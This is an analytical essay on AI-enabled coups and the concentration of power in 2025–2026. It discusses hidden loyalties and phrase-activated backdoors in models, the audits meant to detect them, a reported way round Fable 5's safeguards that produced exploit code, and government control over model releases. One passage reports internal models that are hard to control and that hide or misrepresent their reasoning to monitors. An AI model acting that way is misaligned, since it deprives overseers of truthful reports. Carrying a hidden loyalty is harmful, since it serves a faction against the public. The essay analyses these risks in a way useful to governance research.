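Training AI to follow the law may not prevent an executive coup, because the leader often changes the law first, and a law-abiding AI would then follow the new law. Inserting a hidden loyalty might also be legal, so companies would have to forbid it separately. Filan raised the opposite worry, that perfectly law-abiding AI could make a state too stable. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that a country that automates its army is deciding in advance which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis. He suggested that AI could act on its best prediction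 of how Supreme Court judges would rule if they acted in good faith.

A simpler rule would forbid autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any uprising. Forethought suggests this rule only tentatively, and a government might resist giving up such a weapon. But a machine could probably detect that it was about to fire on people in its own country more reliably than it could settle a dispute over constitutional law.

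Using several suppliers would help most if they were independent of one another. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another's had the power to shut it down, and that companies could check each other's models for hidden loyalties. This would be impossible if one project were far ahead of the rest. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore advises against a single national project unless it is needed to reduce other dangers, such as a reckless race or the theft of models. Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed national project could be safer than the present situation, in which few rules constrain either the companies or the government's use of their AI.

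### Research on hidden loyalties in 2026

Forethought has continued this work, with an emphasis on hidden loyalties. In its *2025 Fundraiser*, it planned to support research in 2026 on detecting them and to work with companies on "system integrity". It has also set aside staff time for helping AI companies develop audits, commenting on their policies and working with think tanks on draft legislation. Its page on Tom Davidson lists two papers from 2026 on how AI should behave, one from April about AI that advises people and one from October about hard cases.

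*AI Integrity* (June 2026) distinguishes tampering that makes a model work badly, which ordinary performance tests can usually catch, from tampering that changes whom the model serves. The second kind includes political bias, backdoors that a particular phrase activates, and sophisticated secret loyalties. A company that finds a bias may still struggle to remove it, because it is hard to trace to particular examples among trillions of words of training data.

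Banerjee is more optimistic in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) and thinks defenders have structural advantages, though they still have work to do. Banerjee is concerned with people who secretly alter a model or its training data, including without the developer's knowledge. A developer has a good chance against such people because it controls the computers, the records and the tests. But in the case that worries Forethought most, the developer's own leaders insert the loyalty, and they control the same things. Outside auditors would then need to see the code and training data without those leaders being able to withdraw their access. METR's team had to let Anthropic redact most of its best evidence in 2026, so reviewers don't yet have that independence even when a company invites them in.

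## Governments, companies and AI power in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, governments and companies used AI to choose bombing targets, fought over who may limit its use, and decided who gets the strongest models. Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, but these cases give some idea of which dangers come first, because they involved AI much weaker than Forethought assumed in its report on coups.

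### Maven and the school in Minab

When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how users plan a strike by clicking and dragging inside one program, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. Maven generated targets in Iran by sifting through surveillance data and intelligence from satellites and other sources, according to Prospect.

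Early reports made Anthropic's chatbot Claude sound central to the campaign. Defense One (2026) corrects this. Claude was only one part of the larger Maven system. Maven helps officers pass a strike up the chain of command for approval, but Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that outsiders don't know exactly how the military used it in Iran. (NATO bought its own version in 2025.)

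At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it killed at least 175 people, including scores of young children. According to Klare, US officials told the New York Times that a military investigation had found the United States responsible. Five months later, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor published its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

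Most accounts of the alleged US attack on a school in Iran cite outdated intelligence. Satellite images from 2013 show the school site inside a Revolutionary Guards compound, according to Prospect. Later images show new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's sources blame people who worked from outdated information, not AI. Maven still drew criticism. An analysis described in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites both outdated data and the "kill chain", the series of steps that ends in an attack.

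Claude's role is even less clear. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the military did not necessarily use the part of Maven that runs on Claude for this strike. heise online reports that Claude was apparently not decisive in choosing targets. US Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role in the strike, citing the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

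These explanations can be reconciled. If a database still listed the school as a military building, faster software would pass on the error sooner and leave reviewers less time to notice it. A slower process might have failed too. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and blamed old maps. Software is also good at comparing new satellite images with old ones, so the military might have avoided the strike by using more AI to check its targets.

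With Maven, people still approved the strikes, whereas in the coup scenarios AI replaces soldiers who would refuse an illegal order. Most soldiers are also much more willing to bomb a foreign enemy than to fire on their own country's parliament. But when each planner can prepare many more strikes, fewer people see each one and they have less time to object. The secrecy afterwards is at least as worrying. While the military withholds its findings, the public can't tell what part AI played, and a supplier may have no way to check whether the military kept to its terms.

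### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already disputing those terms with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The company barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful uses". It said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

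The argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a general shouldn't have to discover during a crisis that a supplier has a veto. The argument for Anthropic's position is that "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. A government can legally hold huge amounts of data about its citizens, and before AI it couldn't employ enough people to read it all.

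The company's two limits also match two important parts of the misuse scenario, mass surveillance and the replacement of soldiers who might refuse orders.

After the negotiations failed, the government went much further than ending the contract. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the company be cut off from military-related business (internetcases, *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic*). On 3 March the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws.

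Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these measures. She wrote that the government normally applies this label to foreign intelligence agencies and terrorists, and that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). According to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, she thought Anthropic would probably win on its claims that the government had punished it for public criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond what the law allows.

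The victory was incomplete. Lin delayed her order by a week so that the government could appeal, and the order clearly covered only one of the two laws. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* says the broader designation stayed in force. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought only an appeals court in Washington could suspend that designation, which would leave Anthropic in much the same practical position as before. Others read Lin's order more broadly. The two sides were still in court in August.

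Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's right to refuse in public, but it couldn't make the Pentagon accept the company's limits, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. A day after the government moved against Anthropic, OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

This exposes a problem with Forethought's proposal to buy military AI from several companies. Using several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to hide a loyalty in the whole army's AI, but it also lets a government turn to another company if one refuses to help. Several suppliers protect against both dangers only if they all have the same limits, which is much more likely if Congress writes those limits into law.

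### Control over the release of models

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The government responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

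A week later Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of organisations could use it, for defence against hackers. On 12 June, the US government directed the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both versions down for everyone. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

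The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it tested eight other models on the same exploit task, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it named the models and the government had the same report, so officials could check the claim.

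Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. The Commerce Department let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and significant computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, but the order had described early access as voluntary.

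Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not want such government control over access to become the long-term norm. OpenAI did not release the model broadly until the administration approved it in July.

Commentators with different politics, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress, have called this licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the order as setting up an involuntary system of preapproval. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, calling it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

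Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require licences unless existing law or a new law from Congress allowed it, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. That may be right, but the Commerce Department used existing export controls instead. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the department withdrew the controls before any court ruled on them. Because OpenAI had just seen this happen, a request was enough to get it to comply.

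The government had a reasonable basis for acting. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The company also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open process set out in law. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

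The secrecy around the administration's framework is harder to defend. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's analysis, followed that analysis in October with *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare. Conner (2026) says it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

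In the Center's example, a president could abuse such a system by having the government name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The party with access would have months to use the best AI for strategy and advertising, and the public might never find out. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. But such an arrangement would be the exclusive access that Forethought warned about, and a president could set it up without owning an AI company or altering a model.

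### The models that companies keep

AI companies already have exclusive access to their strongest models. Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release these models. The models are hard to contain or control in internal tests, and some hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. Employees are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, and some want the companies to stop training new ones.

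OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the training of one recent model to improve security.

The claims come from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the companies has measured how far ahead the internal models are. Companies have always had better models internally than the ones they sell, but if they kept their best models for internal use only, the next release would no longer end that lead. They could still sell products built with a model without releasing the model itself. If such models also speed up research, as METR found inside Anthropic, the lead could grow.

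The June order might not help much with this. Its 30 days of early access come before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so a company that never shares a model may never reach that point. The order lets developers ask whether it covers a model still in development, but the question has to come from them. The framework may deal with internal models, but it is unpublished, so the public can't check.

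However, these models are poorly suited to helping a company leader seize power. That would require AI that obeys, and the employees' main complaint is that the models don't reliably obey anyone. The danger would increase if a company made a model that reliably obeyed but kept it private.

### Covert influence campaigns

In October OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind two foreign influence campaigns, which it called "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Dark Clark was a Russian campaign whose operators ran a Social Research Center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, while they tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

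The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, but also to make fake leaked documents. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that people in Latin America did much of the center's published research themselves, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, with more after the war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

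The effects of these influence campaigns are uncertain. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found false stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. By contrast, a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August, built around a supposed expert institute in Israel, appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

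The October campaigns reached some people, so they were not complete failures, but nobody has shown that either one changed an election or even many people's opinions. The operators' own reports are weak evidence because the operators were trying to impress their superiors. The most successful part, getting editors to publish false stories, is a tactic much older than AI.

These campaigns therefore show propaganda becoming a little cheaper to produce. They provide little evidence about how AI could be used at home by a ruler who may already control television stations and the police. They also depended on a supplier that could see what its customers were doing. Next time, Russia could avoid OpenAI's monitoring and account bans by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

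### Whether existing checks are working

Power became more concentrated in 2026. At the start of the year, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release a model. By July the US government had shown it could get a model withdrawn within hours, and had delayed another just by asking. Meanwhile, the companies were considering whether to keep their best models to themselves permanently.

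Several checks also worked. A judge ruled against the president in a national security case, and employees gave a journalist information their companies had not made public. The administration allowed Anthropic's models back on the market, although it could have found reasons not to if it had wanted to cripple the company. Nobody used AI to cancel an election or arrest an opposition leader. This is some evidence that American institutions can still restrain people who have better AI than everyone else.

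It is weaker evidence about the future, partly because of speed. Lin's order was due to take effect a month after the designation of Anthropic, which is quick for a court but could be too slow if AI progress became several times faster. The checks also depend on people whom AI might replace. For example, employees can warn the public about an internal model only while the company still needs employees to build it.

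The checks worked worst when the government kept the evidence to itself. Judge Lin could read the Pentagon's explanation of why it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cited the company's "hostile manner through the press", as the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports. But the administration has not published its framework for releasing models, and five months after the Minab strike the Pentagon had not published its findings. Control over AI seems to be concentrating faster than the checks on it are adapting. Congress could slow this by requiring the administration to publish its framework and giving companies a quick way to challenge an order in court, as the Center for American Progress recommends. Such a law would be easier to pass now than after a president has begun to rely on the secrecy.
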